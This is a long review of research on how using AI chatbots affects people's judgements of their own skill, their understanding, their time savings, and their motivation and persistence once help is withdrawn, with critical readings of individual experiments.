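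Bayes' rule gives *ψ*. Suppose someone in the tycoon's territory finds gold in a mine that they think pays 70% of the time. The probability that the tycoon didn't intervene and the mine paid is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the probability that the tycoon left the gold is 0.3, so *ψ* = 0.49 / 0.79, or 62%. If they think the mine pays only 30% of the time, *ψ* falls to 41%. Rocks get full weight because the tycoon never leaves them, so people who learn less from gold than from rocks here are reasoning correctly.

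The same arithmetic helps explain the maze players. Someone who thinks highly of their own skill should credit it with more of their wins, just as someone who thinks highly of a mine should credit it with more of the gold. This half of the loop can be sound reasoning, but it starts from a prior belief, so a student who already overrates herself will count too many of the chatbot's successes as her own.

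In the 2021 experiment, a model based on how often each person thought the character had stepped in explained their choices better than one based on the true rate of 30%. In the earlier sample of 255, people were more likely to repeat a winning choice when they credited it to themselves, and to repeat a losing one when they blamed the character, but both effects were small, at less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

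The 31 participants in the 2021 experiment also had their brains scanned as they played. Activity in the ventral striatum, a deep region that responds to reward, followed plain surprise at the result. Activity in part of the dorsal striatum fitted better with surprise weighted by *ψ*, and activity in the anterior insula and the inferior frontal gyrus followed *ψ* itself. This suggests that the brain works out who caused a result and uses the answer to adjust how much it learns. But the two kinds of surprise were highly correlated (0.81), and an analysis that included both could not separate them, so the division between the two parts of the striatum rests on which model fitted each location better.

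People seem to learn to recognise help before they learn to discount it. Cohen, Nussenbaum and colleagues (2020), in *The rational use of causal inference to guide reinforcement learning*, gave a version of the mining game to 90 people aged 7 to 25. A kind millionaire replaced the tycoon, and after each result participants said whether the hidden character had caused it. Participants of all ages blamed the robber for rocks and credited the millionaire with gold. The choices of most adolescents and adults fitted models that discount outcomes caused by the hidden character, while those of most children aged 7 to 12 fitted a simpler model that treats all gold alike, whoever put it there.

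So a child may know that a tutor program supplied an answer and still learn from the success as if it were entirely their own. Cohen and colleagues offer a milder reading, that children gave less weight to their guesses about an invisible character because they were less sure of them. Visible help might produce a different result. Adults do not always discount fully either. In one experiment in *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, people choosing between lotteries kept learning from feedback sources they knew were completely unreliable.

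### The pull towards taking credit

People tend to credit successes to themselves and blame failures on something else, a pattern called self-serving bias. Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004) combined 266 studies and found that people attributed good events to more internal, lasting and general causes than bad ones. The average difference was large, at 0.96 standard deviations, and nearly all samples showed it. This suggests that users of assistive systems will more often take too much credit for a success than too little.

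The mining game supports the same conclusion. The tycoon and the bandit stepped in equally often, but Dorfman and colleagues found that participants suspected a hidden character more after losses than after wins. People may notice interference more quickly than help. Cohen's younger participants were an exception. They were more inclined than older ones to credit gold to the hidden character.

*Blaming luck, claiming skill* (Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) used a touchscreen game to show how the bias can arise. Players hit cartoon moles that popped out of holes for less than a second. In some stretches, a hit earned good feedback only if it landed close enough to the mole's centre. In others, the feedback was random. The game switched between the two without notice, about every 28 trials. After each hit, players judged whether the feedback had reflected skill or chance. The researchers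 analysed 51 of the 66 people they recruited, excluding those who did no better than guessing or gave nearly the same answer throughout.

Players were much more likely to answer "skill" after good feedback than after bad. A slight lean that way was reasonable, since good feedback was a little more common in the skill stretches (56%) than in the random ones (50%). But that difference alone would raise the probability of skill from 50% to only about 53% after a success. The players' stronger lean led them to mistake chance for skill more often after successes, and skill for chance more often after failures.

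Okamoto and colleagues fitted a model to these judgements and traced the bias to two sources. Players gave more weight to good feedback than to bad, and they overestimated their own aim. They behaved as if the zone that counted as a good hit were almost twice as wide as it was. A player who wrongly thinks a hit was on target will expect good feedback, and so will credit praise to skill and blame criticism on chance. Overestimated aim explained more of the players' choices than the uneven weighting did. The researchers acknowledge that players might instead have misjudged how strict the game was. They think this is less likely because players had completed 80 practice trials in which they learned each time whether skill or chance had been at work.

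This source of bias could make hidden assistance even harder to notice, because the more highly a gamer rates her aim, the less a quietly corrected hit will surprise her. Players weighted good feedback more heavily, which conflicts with the maze experiment, where people learned more from losses. Okamoto and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks, because bad feedback was especially hard to interpret in theirs. These conflicting results are a reason not to assume a single rule for whether success or failure teaches people more about themselves.

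### How much a helped success should count

None of these experiments used a real assistive system. The tycoon replaced the whole result, whereas a chatbot usually supplies part of it. Participants in the mining game were also learning about mines, so the results had little bearing on their opinion of themselves. Zamfir and Dayan's model represents skill as a single number, but a chatbot user can hold separate beliefs about how well she does with the tool and alone. Experiments in which people judge their own performance after using AI come closer to that situation.

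The models also show how heavily a user should discount a helped success. Cleo, who learned nothing about herself from ten of them, may have been close to right. Suppose a chatbot steps in on nine problems out of ten and always gets them right, and a student would solve 70% alone. By the formula for *ψ*, each success should count only about 7% as much as an unaided one. The student would need about fourteen such successes to learn as much about her own skill as she would from solving one problem alone.

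She also has to know how often she was helped. Over 100 problems, the chatbot solves 90 and she solves 7 of the other 10, so she sees 97 correct answers. If she knows that the chatbot solved 90, she can work out that she gets 70% right by herself. If she thinks it solved only 50, she will conclude that she got 47 of the remaining 50, or 94%. If she thinks it solved 95, she will credit herself with 2 out of 5, or 40%. The more a system helps, the more a small mistake about the amount of help distorts its user's estimate of her own skill, even if the rest of her reasoning is correct.

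## How people judge their own ability after using AI

Psychologists studied how looking up answers online affects people's confidence in their own knowledge before chatbots existed. In 2015, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil had people search online for explanations, such as how a zipper works. These people then rated their ability to explain unrelated subjects more highly than people who had not searched did. Adrian Ward reported in 2021 that people who used Google to answer general knowledge questions became more confident in their own memory and predicted that they would know more later without the internet. In 2023, Emmaline Eliseev and Elizabeth Marsh reproduced the 2015 effect by comparing people who searched for explanations with people who only read them.

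Ward's explanation was that online search is so quick and smooth that people lose track of where their own knowledge ends. A chatbot might add to this confusion because it solves the user's exact problem. But it also answers in a separate window, in words the user did not write, which should make it easier for users to tell its work from their own.

### A logic test with a chatbot

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logical reasoning problems from the American Law School Admission Test. ChatGPT (GPT-4o) appeared beside each problem, and participants had to send it at least one message before they answered. On average, they got 13.0 problems right but thought they had got 16.5 right. In an earlier study, 3,543 people who worked on the same problems without AI averaged 9.5. The paper describes a gain of three points and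 an overestimate of four, though both figures are about 3.5.

The team's second study does not support the conclusion that the chatbot made people overconfident. For that study, the researchers recruited their own comparison group, 452 people in all, and promised a small bonus for accurate estimates.

| | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
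| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

The group that used ChatGPT and the group that didn't overestimated themselves by almost the same amount. They were also about equally poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. On a measure of how well their confidence in individual answers did this, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the ChatGPT group scored 0.62 and the other group scored 0.61.

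The people using ChatGPT may mostly have overestimated the chatbot. In the first study, they thought ChatGPT would get about 17.7 problems right by itself, but it averaged 13.7 over 100 runs. About 59% described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Someone who does that and thinks the chatbot is nearly always right will expect a high score without attributing it to their own ability. Newer models make far fewer mistakes on such problems, so an estimate of 17 might now be too low.

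Fernandes and colleagues also asked participants how many problems they would solve without AI. The average answer was 11.6 both before and after the test, so unlike in Ward's results with Google, an hour or less with the chatbot did not raise people's opinion of their own reasoning. The average was also lower than the 13.6 that the unaided group in the second study believed they had scored, although that group had just taken the test unaided and the ChatGPT users were only imagining doing so. The researchers never tested the ChatGPT users without AI, so nobody knows how accurate their guesses were.

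### The link between skill and self-assessment

People who do badly on a test usually overestimate their score by a lot, while people who do well overestimate it less or even underestimate it. This pattern is called the Dunning–Kruger effect, and some researchers regard it as partly a statistical artefact. To see whether AI changed it, Fernandes and colleagues fitted a model in which

share of problems a person thinks they solved = Φ((*θ* + *b*) / *σ*)

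Here *θ* is skill, and Φ, the normal distribution function, converts skill into the share of problems the person actually solves. The bias, *b*, shifts everyone's estimate up or down. The noise, *σ*, is larger when people know less about their own skill. At *σ* = 1, estimates rise and fall fully with skill. Above 1, weak and strong performers both give estimates closer to the middle, which produces the Dunning–Kruger pattern.

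In the first study, *σ* was 1.78 without AI and 1.01 with it, and *b* was 0.23 without AI and 0.45 with it. Putting these values into the formula gives the following estimates for a weak and a strong performer:

| Problems solved out of 20 | Estimate without AI | Estimate with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| 15 | 13.9 | 17.3 |

Weak performers judged their own ability no more accurately with AI than without it. The difference came from strong performers, who slightly underestimated themselves without AI and overestimated themselves with it. In the second study, *σ* was again close to 1 with AI (1.13) and higher without it (1.53), but the bias no longer differed clearly between the groups.

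In a simple comparison, weaker performers still overestimate more. In the first study, the lowest-scoring group using ChatGPT overestimated by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. This is partly because people near the top of a 20-point scale have little room to overestimate.

The model also uses a person's score with ChatGPT as a measure of their skill, which is doubtful. More than half of the participants scored 14, 15 or 16, close to ChatGPT's average, and nobody scored above 16. With so little spread, there was little difference in skill for people to misjudge. The researchers themselves suggest that AI may have made people equally skilled but still unaware of how well they were doing.

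In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) built on this study to propose a broader account called metacognitive decoupling, where metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking. Koch argues that AI separates four things that usually rise and fall together: the quality of people's work, how well they understand it, how able they think they are, and how accurate that belief is. In this account, AI improves the work far more than the understanding, people judge themselves by the work, and the accuracy of their self-judgments stays the same or declines.

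Some evidence supports parts of this account. Koch cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI system expressed, even after the system was no longer available. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes another possible mechanism, in which fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check themselves. In *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, people made diagnostic decisions with varying amounts of help, and the confidence of those who worked unaided matched their accuracy most closely.

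Koch's four-way distinction is useful, but the evidence does not show that AI generally inflates people's view of their own ability. Koch's paper states that the gap between actual and estimated performance widens with AI, but in the second logic study the gap was the same size with and without AI. If people judged their ability by what they produced with AI, their guesses about working alone should have risen after the test, but they stayed at 11.6. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-point final test, and every group did better than it had predicted. People who had worked without AI underestimated themselves by 0.9 points and those with ordinary AI help by 0.5, but the differences between the groups were not significant.

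### Feeling that one understands

Users may know that a chatbot produced an answer and still think they understand it better than they do. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared self-rated and graded understanding in 85 people, mostly students at European universities. Each participant used one of four chatbots to learn an academic concept and to solve a coin-weighing puzzle. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, which a researcher graded.

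One chatbot was standard and gave a full answer at once. The researchers designed the other three after interviewing 16 students. The "future-self" design asked users to restate each answer in their own words, then corrected their misunderstandings. The contrastive design presented counterarguments and common misconceptions, with questions about them. The guided-hints design broke the problem into steps and withheld the solution until users had tried it themselves.

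On the concept task, users of the standard chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 but scored only 1.90 out of 3, the lowest of the four groups. Those who had to restate the answers rated themselves lower, at 4.32, and scored higher, at 2.36, the closest match between self-rated and graded understanding. On the puzzle, the standard group again scored lowest, at 1.40 out of 4.

Guided hints helped most on the puzzle, where their users scored 1.14 standard deviations above users of the standard chatbot. This was the only significant difference in grades between the standard chatbot and any alternative. Users of guided hints hardly ever pressed the buttons for a hint or a solution, so the step-by-step conversation seems to have been enough. People found the contrastive design the most mentally demanding but the least frustrating, perhaps because they could skip its questions, of which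 they answered fewer than a third.

The experiment provides stronger evidence about learning than about confidence. The paper reports no clear test of whether felt understanding differed between the designs, and the gap between 4.65 and 4.32 is only a third of a point. All four groups used AI, so the experiment cannot show that a chatbot made anyone more confident than a textbook would have. The standard chatbot also gave longer answers and lacked the quiz and summary buttons of the other three, which may explain part of the difference in grades.

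### Confidence in working alone

Other people lose confidence as they work with a chatbot. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) had 302 native English speakers write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words in 30 minutes, with GPT-4.1 available in a panel beside the text. Before each message to the model, participants rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that they could complete the task on their own. They also rated how much they trusted the model to support them.

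With each exchange, self-efficacy fell by an average of 0.115 points and trust rose by 0.111. Participants averaged between four and five exchanges, so the typical change was about half a point. But the average hides large differences between people:

| Change in self-efficacy | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Stable (ended within one point of the start, with no large swing) | 56.6% |
| Fell by two points or more | 27.5% |
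| Fell by two points or more, then recovered | 10.9% |
| Rose by two points or more | 4.0% |
| Rose by two points or more, then fell back | 1.0% |

People whose self-efficacy fell asked the model to edit their text more often, while those whose self-efficacy recovered asked it for feedback more often. Park and colleagues suggest that repeated editing by the model leaves people fewer chances to make decisions and credit themselves for the result. The causation could also run the other way, since writers who already doubt their ability have good reason to ask for edits.

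The model may not have caused the decline. Nobody wrote the essay without AI, and half an hour of timed writing could lower people's confidence by itself. Participants also started at about 6 on a 7-point scale, so their ratings had much more room to fall than to rise. The first rating was about academic writing in general, while the later ones were about the specific essay, so part of the change may come from the wording.

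A much smaller experiment seems to have found the opposite. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-efficacy*, had 13 Korean undergraduates write two essays each, with ChatGPT helping with ideas, sentences, both or neither. On a scale from 0 to 100, average self-efficacy was 82 with help on both, 80 with help on ideas, 77 with help on sentences and 62 with none. Self-efficacy fell between the first and second essays for all five students who had help with sentences.

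Each group had only two to five people, so these figures are little more than anecdotes. Every confidence interval for the differences between groups included zero, and the low average without AI came largely from one student who was used to writing with AI. The questionnaire's wording is more useful to examine. Most of its statements were about the essay just written, such as whether the student had been able to use evidence effectively, so students who had full help could truthfully agree no matter who had found the evidence. Several of these students also said that the text did not sound like them and that they felt less attached to it.

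### What each question measures

These studies asked about different kinds of confidence, so their findings need not conflict. For example, a student who writes an essay with a chatbot may rightly think the essay is good, wrongly think she understands its argument, and doubt that she could write another one alone.

| Study | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues | Their score with AI | About 4 points too high, but no worse than people without AI |
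| Fernandes and colleagues | Their likely score without AI | Unchanged by using AI |
| Eleftheriou and colleagues | How well they understood | High with the standard chatbot, despite the lowest grades |
| Park and colleagues | Whether they could finish the essay alone | Fell slightly on average, stable for most |
| Song and colleagues | Mostly how well they had managed the essay just written | Higher with AI, but far too few people to be sure |

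Park's question is the closest to self-efficacy as Bandura defined it. Zamfir and Dayan's equations can't easily explain the drop some participants reported, because in them a success never lowers belief. But those equations leave out what people learn by watching someone else do the task. Park and colleagues suggest that writers compared themselves with a model that produced polished text faster than they could. An essay writer sees her own draft next to the improved version, while people solving logic problems had less to compare because they never found out which answers were wrong.

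None of the studies in the table tested the same people later without AI. Eleftheriou and colleagues came closest by grading answers that people wrote themselves, but they did so immediately after the chat. The lack of a later test matters most for the writing experiment, because without a measure of how well participants wrote alone, we can't tell whether a fall in confidence was unwarranted or corrected a rating that started too high.

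None of these studies asked people directly what had caused their success, as Zamfir and Dayan did in the maze game. The closest measures come from Park and colleagues, who had people rate at the end how much they felt like the essay's author and how much they felt in control of writing it. People whose self-efficacy had fallen scored lower on both than people whose self-efficacy had stayed stable. Their essays also contained more of the model's wording and ideas. As a group, they claimed less credit and had contributed less, which is consistent with accurate attribution.

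### Misjudged time savings

People also misjudge how much time AI saves them. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, used 24 tasks that take less than five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56 or finding the spelling error in a sentence. In one of their three studies, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take, some with help from AI and the rest with help from another person. A second sample of 1,001 people then did the tasks, either alone or with GPT-4o.

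| | Predicted time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People estimated their own speed fairly accurately but greatly overestimated how much time AI would save them. The actual saving was too small to be statistically reliable, and on the easier tasks AI made people 10 seconds slower. They expected far less of a human helper, even a highly intelligent one, predicting a saving of only about 11 seconds. Across all the tasks, people spent an average of 49 seconds writing their prompts and 38 seconds on the replies, so a faster model would not help much. This may not hold for long jobs, where typing a request takes up a small part of the total time.

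Participants correctly predicted how much effort the tasks would take with AI, but they overestimated the effort of working alone, predicting 2.66 on a seven-point scale compared with an actual 2.36. People who make this mistake may hand a task to AI because they think doing it themselves would be harder than it is.

People also used AI more than they expected to. In a separate study of 498 people, participants chose AI for 47% of tasks, while those asked about their preferences chose it for 33%. On the easier tasks, the figures were 38% and 20%.

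To find out whether experience corrects these errors, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned 592 people to start with two tasks using AI, two tasks alone, or no tasks. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Afterwards, the group that had started with AI was also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster.

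The researchers conclude that using AI makes the error worse. Because people were randomly assigned, early use probably caused the difference, but the researchers measured it by people's agreement with a single statement rather than by a new estimate of time. People who had used only AI also had no experience of doing the tasks alone for comparison. The researchers acknowledge that these people may have chosen AI again simply because they had started with it.

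The same team found a similar illusion in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study of 1,237 people with a nearly identical design. AI saved 26 seconds on the harder tasks and no reliable amount on the easy ones, but it lowered the effort people felt by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. Yu and colleagues suggest that people may mistake this ease for speed. The people who made the predictions had not done the tasks, so if the suggestion is right, they must have formed that impression during earlier use of AI.

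## Motivation and persistence when help is withdrawn

People who have had help with a task may do it less well, or be less willing to try, once the help stops. In 1982, Jerry Avorn and Ellen Langer tested this with 72 nursing-home residents and a simple jigsaw puzzle. They randomly divided the residents into three groups. Over several sessions, one group worked on the puzzle with someone who helped them complete it, another worked with someone who only encouraged them, and the third was left alone. When the residents later did the puzzle by themselves, the encouraged group did better than before, while the helped group did worse. The helped group was also less confident and found the puzzle harder.

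Avorn and Langer thought that the residents had taken the help as a sign that they could not manage alone, and that well-meaning staff might cause some of the disability seen in nursing homes. Residents also lost practice when a helper placed the puzzle pieces, but that can only explain why they failed to improve. Lost confidence better explains why they got worse. However, the researchers measured confidence without manipulating it, so doing badly may have made the residents less confident instead of the reverse. Chatbot users usually ask for help themselves, so they have less reason than the residents to take it as a judgement on their ability.

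### Fractions with and without a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that tested for a similar effect in 1,222 American adults. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. Just over half of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The chatbot already had each problem and its solution, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone did the same three test problems alone. The AI group knew that some problems would come without the chatbot, but not which ones.

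Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers. Liu and colleagues therefore treat skipping as a sign of low persistence. The second experiment repeated the first with some corrections, and the third used reading comprehension questions.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, control group | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
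| 1. Fractions (305 people analysed) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions (585 people analysed) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (difference not significant) |
| 3. Reading (168 people analysed) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The large gap in the first experiment may come from which participants were analysed. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. People with the chatbot could solve the practice problems by copying its answers, so weak participants stayed in the AI group but were removed from the control group. The exclusions removed 6 of 191 people from the AI group (3%) and 43 of 163 from the control group (26%). If none of the excluded people could have solved any test problems, including them would give both groups an average of about 55%, and the gap would disappear. This is the worst case, but because the researchers' exclusions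 could explain the whole gap, the first experiment cannot show by itself that AI did any harm.

Liu and colleagues corrected the problem in the second experiment. All 667 participants first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded those who solved none or failed the attention check. This removed about 12% of each group. The control group also had a sidebar showing solutions they had already seen, so that both groups lost something before the test. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but remained statistically significant. Among people who had solved all three easy problems, it was 7 points.

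The evidence on persistence is weaker. In the second experiment, the groups' skip rates differed by only 3 points, which could easily be chance. Skipping may also not measure persistence alone. Liu and colleagues describe it as independent of ability, but someone who cannot do a problem has more reason to skip it. They also counted skips as wrong answers, so the results for skipping and for problems solved overlap. In the first experiment, the AI group's skip rate was 9 points higher than the control group's, and its rate of wrong answers, not counting skips, was 8 points higher. In the second, both differences were 3 points. Skipping therefore accounts for at most about half of the gap in problems solved.

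Some of the control group's greater persistence may also have come from the instructions. In the second experiment, the researchers encouraged the control group to use pen and paper and take their time, and encouraged the AI group to use the chatbot.

### People who asked for answers

At the end of the second experiment, most people in the AI group said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers.

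| Main use of the chatbot | Share of the AI group | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped | Change in problems solved since the pretest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 61% | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
| Hints or clarifications | 27% | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
| None | 12% | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
| (Control group) | – | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

The people who asked the chatbot for answers solved fewer test problems than every other group, and skipped more problems than the control group and the people who asked for hints. But they chose to use the chatbot that way, so they may have been less able or less interested from the start. The groups did not differ significantly in the pretest, but its three easy problems were a crude measure. The people who ignored the chatbot solved 89% of the test problems, compared with 77% in the control group, although both groups had worked without AI.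 Those who ignored it were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with, in ways the pretest did not detect.

The randomised comparison helps estimate how much this matters. If the chatbot made no difference to people who used it for hints or ignored it, the overall gap of 6 points would come entirely from the 61% who asked for answers, and asking for answers would have lowered their scores by about 10 points. They scored 12 points below the control group, so on this assumption, asking for answers caused most of that difference. The estimate is rough because the 6-point gap is itself uncertain and hints may have helped some people or harmed others.

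The 11-point decline since the pretest does not establish that people lost skill, because the test was harder. The pretest contained only one-step problems, while two of the three test problems had several steps. The control group may have coped with the harder problems because they had practised on 11 problems in between. People who copied 11 answers had little practice, and could have scored lower without losing any skill.

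### Reading questions

In the third experiment, Liu and colleagues gave people pairs of short texts and asked how the writer of one would respond to the other. Participants answered five questions with or without GPT-5, then everyone answered three more without it. The AI group solved fewer of the last three and skipped more. Both differences were significant, and remained so when the researchers removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group to make the groups equal in size.

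This is the best evidence in the paper that people became less persistent, but it rests on few skipped questions. An 8% skip rate among 85 people means about 20 questions, compared with two or three in the control group. Liu and colleagues also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, because nobody could read the texts that fast. Some skips may therefore have been quick guesses by people who wanted to finish, which is still a sign of low effort.

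All three experiments lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately after they lost access to the chatbot. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effects last for hours or build up over months.

### Boredom after returning to solo work

People may also find unaided work less interesting after using AI. Wu and colleagues (*Scientific Reports*, 2025) reported on four studies in which more than 3,500 people did office tasks, such as drafting an email or writing a performance review. Some participants used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second alone, while others did both alone (Fortune, 2025). The researchers report that intrinsic motivation fell by an average of 11% and boredom rose by 20% when people moved from the AI task to the solo one (American Association for Physician Leadership, *Research*). Both measures stayed about the same for people who worked alone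 throughout.

These percentages are changes between two tasks. If ChatGPT had made the first task unusually enjoyable, people could have lost 11% of their motivation and still ended up as motivated as those who never used it. The researchers suggest that AI removes the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the most interesting. People's sense of control fell while they used AI but returned when they worked alone, so a continuing loss of control cannot explain their boredom.

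Lee, Yin and colleagues compared two ways of using AI in a 2026 experiment with about 270 professionals. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes how they assigned people to write a text by hand, develop their own ideas with AI, or copy and paste the AI's output. Everyone then wrote a second text without AI. After each task, participants rated their self-efficacy (defined as confidence in doing the task without AI), their psychological ownership (the feeling that the result was theirs), and how meaningful the work was.

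After the first task, people who had copied rated their ownership nearly 20% lower than people who had written by hand, and their self-efficacy and the meaning of the work nearly 10% lower. But they enjoyed the task more and were more satisfied with the result, by up to 29%. After the second task, their self-efficacy and sense of meaning were still lower, and they were 21% less satisfied than people who had written by hand both times. People who had worked with the AI on their own ideas gave similar ratings to people who wrote by hand, and did not have the same drop in satisfaction.

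Unlike the other studies, this experiment shows that the drop in satisfaction was more than a return to normal after an enjoyable task, because people who had copied ended up less satisfied than the comparison group. The researchers also assigned people to copy or collaborate, whereas Liu's participants chose for themselves, and the harm still appeared mainly among people who let the AI do the work. Their self-efficacy was lower after the second task even though they had just written a text alone, and Bandura considered this kind of direct experience the best source of confidence.

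The Penn State study concludes that people cannot easily undo these losses by returning to unaided work, which is too strong a claim for an experiment that lasted 20 to 30 minutes and included one unaided task. The results are also ratings, and a person who feels less confident or satisfied may work just as hard. The loss of ownership is better supported. *Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026), a study of 408 people, also found that using AI reduced people's sense of ownership and meaning, though less so among those satisfied with their jobs.

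### The effect of an AI label

People may also try less hard because they think no human is involved. In *Same Feedback, Different Source*, Morris and Maes (2026) had 148 people follow a tutorial on making pictures with code. Claude Sonnet 4, prompted the same way for everyone, gave each person feedback on their work. Two groups knew that the feedback came from AI, and one received it after 5 seconds and the other after 60. The third group also waited 60 seconds, but the researchers told them that a human teaching assistant had written the feedback.

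Of the 50 people in the third group, 23 did not believe this. The other 27 spent about 16 minutes on each part of the tutorial, compared with about 12 minutes for people who waited equally long for feedback labelled as AI. The difference is sizeable, but it missed the stricter significance threshold the researchers had set in advance to account for testing five outcomes. Leaving out the doubters also makes the comparison less than fully random, because people who believe what they are told about a tutor may differ from others in ways that affect how long they work.

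Participants who doubted the claim that their feedback came from a human spent less time on the tutorial and wrote simpler code than those who knew it came from AI. About a quarter of the doubters said they had skimmed the feedback, compared with 7–10% of the other groups. Morris and Maes suspect that an unconvincing claim of human help discourages people more than an honest AI label does. If so, a teacher who sends students AI feedback under their own name risks reducing the students' effort.

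Thinking that AI made something can reduce people's effort even when they don't use AI themselves. In an experiment that Brookings describes, participants put less effort into judging advertising slogans when researchers labelled the same slogans as AI-made. The label only slightly reduced how meaningful they found the task. Neither experiment tested what happens when help ends, but both suggest that people's effort depends partly on who they think is doing the work.

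### Evidence that AI raises motivation

Most classroom research, by contrast, links generative AI to higher motivation. In an article republished by Stuff (2025), the educational psychologist Yurou Wang describes a University of Alabama team's analysis of 71 studies, which found that generative AI tools had moderate positive effects on motivation and engagement on average. The effects were larger when students used the tools regularly, had guidance from teachers and kept control over how they used them. Tools that gave feedback or tutoring also did better than tools that only produced content. This is consistent with the differences between hints and answers in Liu's experiment and between collaborating and copying in Lee and Yin's.

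*Advancing Educational Outcomes with Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, McKaller and colleagues, 2025), which appears to describe the same project, reports that AI raised academic motivation by an average of 0.74 standard deviations across 73 studies and 8,342 people. Neither account separates motivation while students still had the tool from motivation after they lost it, so the average does not contradict Wu's results. Wang and colleagues also warn that more than 50 of the 71 studies lacked a clear theory of motivation and that some used weak methods. They doubt that the research can yet tell whether students became more interested in learning or just found the tasks easier.

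A newer analysis, *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), has the same gap. It combined 42 studies with 6,059 students in total and found an average gain in motivation of 0.76 standard deviations. Each study compared students who learned with generative AI with others who learned similar material without it, and measured motivation by questionnaire at the end. Fang and colleagues recorded the subject, the students' level of education, the length of the course and the type of device, but not whether students could still use the AI when they answered the questionnaire.

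The results also varied widely. Fang and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new setting could be anywhere from −0.69 to 2.22 standard deviations. If effects are normally distributed, as their model assumes, AI would lower motivation in about one in seven settings. The average gain was 0.89 among university students and 0.31 in primary schools. It was 0.95 in language courses and close to zero in science. They treat these differences as exploratory because the studies also differed in many other ways. If the benefit came only from novelty, it should shrink in longer courses, but they found no clear sign that it did.

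Other analyses are too broad to settle the matter. Yeo and Lansford's (2025) *Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Educational Functioning* reviewed 228 studies of many types of AI and found a large positive effect on "psychological functioning", a much wider category than motivation. Individual studies can better show why AI might help. *Effects of Gen-AI integrated science reading activity* found that primary school students who read about science with AI support became more interested in reading than students who did the usual activity. It linked this to greater autonomy, competence and relatedness, the three needs in self-determination theory. But the study took place in one school and did not randomly assign students.

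A student can enjoy a language course more because a chatbot corrects her without embarrassing her, and still be bored by the next exercise she has to do alone. The classroom studies mostly asked how students felt about learning after days or weeks with AI, while Wu and Liu looked at the first few minutes without it. To connect these findings, researchers would need to take the tool away at the end of a course, then measure students' interest and how long they keep trying.

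### Why people might give up sooner

Several explanations could account for the drop in persistence in Liu's experiments. Liu and colleagues propose two but tested neither. One is that people who see a chatbot finish problems in seconds may come to expect any problem to take seconds, which makes their own work feel slow and laborious. The other is that they miss the chance to find out what they can do, so they have less reason to believe that effort will pay off. Other studies measured possible causes, but most did not observe whether people gave up.

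| Study | Possible causes the researchers measured | Behaviour they reported after help ended |
|---|---|---|
| Avorn and Langer | Confidence, perceived difficulty | Performance on the puzzle |
| Liu and colleagues | None | Solving and skipping problems |
| Wu and colleagues | Sense of control, boredom | None |
| Lee, Yin and colleagues | Self-efficacy, ownership, meaning | None |
| Morris and Maes | Interest, feeling watched or judged | None, as the feedback continued |

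**Lost self-efficacy.** Bandura's theory predicts that people who doubt themselves after using AI will give up sooner. The evidence that using AI lowers confidence is mixed. Confidence fell among participants who copied in Lee and Yin's study and among some of Park's essay writers, but people who used ChatGPT for logic problems did not change their estimates of how well they would do alone. Even if Liu's participants did lose confidence, they may have lost it only after struggling with the first test problem.

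Unaided work may feel duller or harder simply by contrast with the easier work before it. The ratings from Wu's studies and the swing from high to low satisfaction among Lee and Yin's copiers both fit this explanation. If contrast is the cause, the effect is not specific to AI, and people who first solved very easy problems by themselves should also skip more of the harder ones. None of these experiments included such a group.

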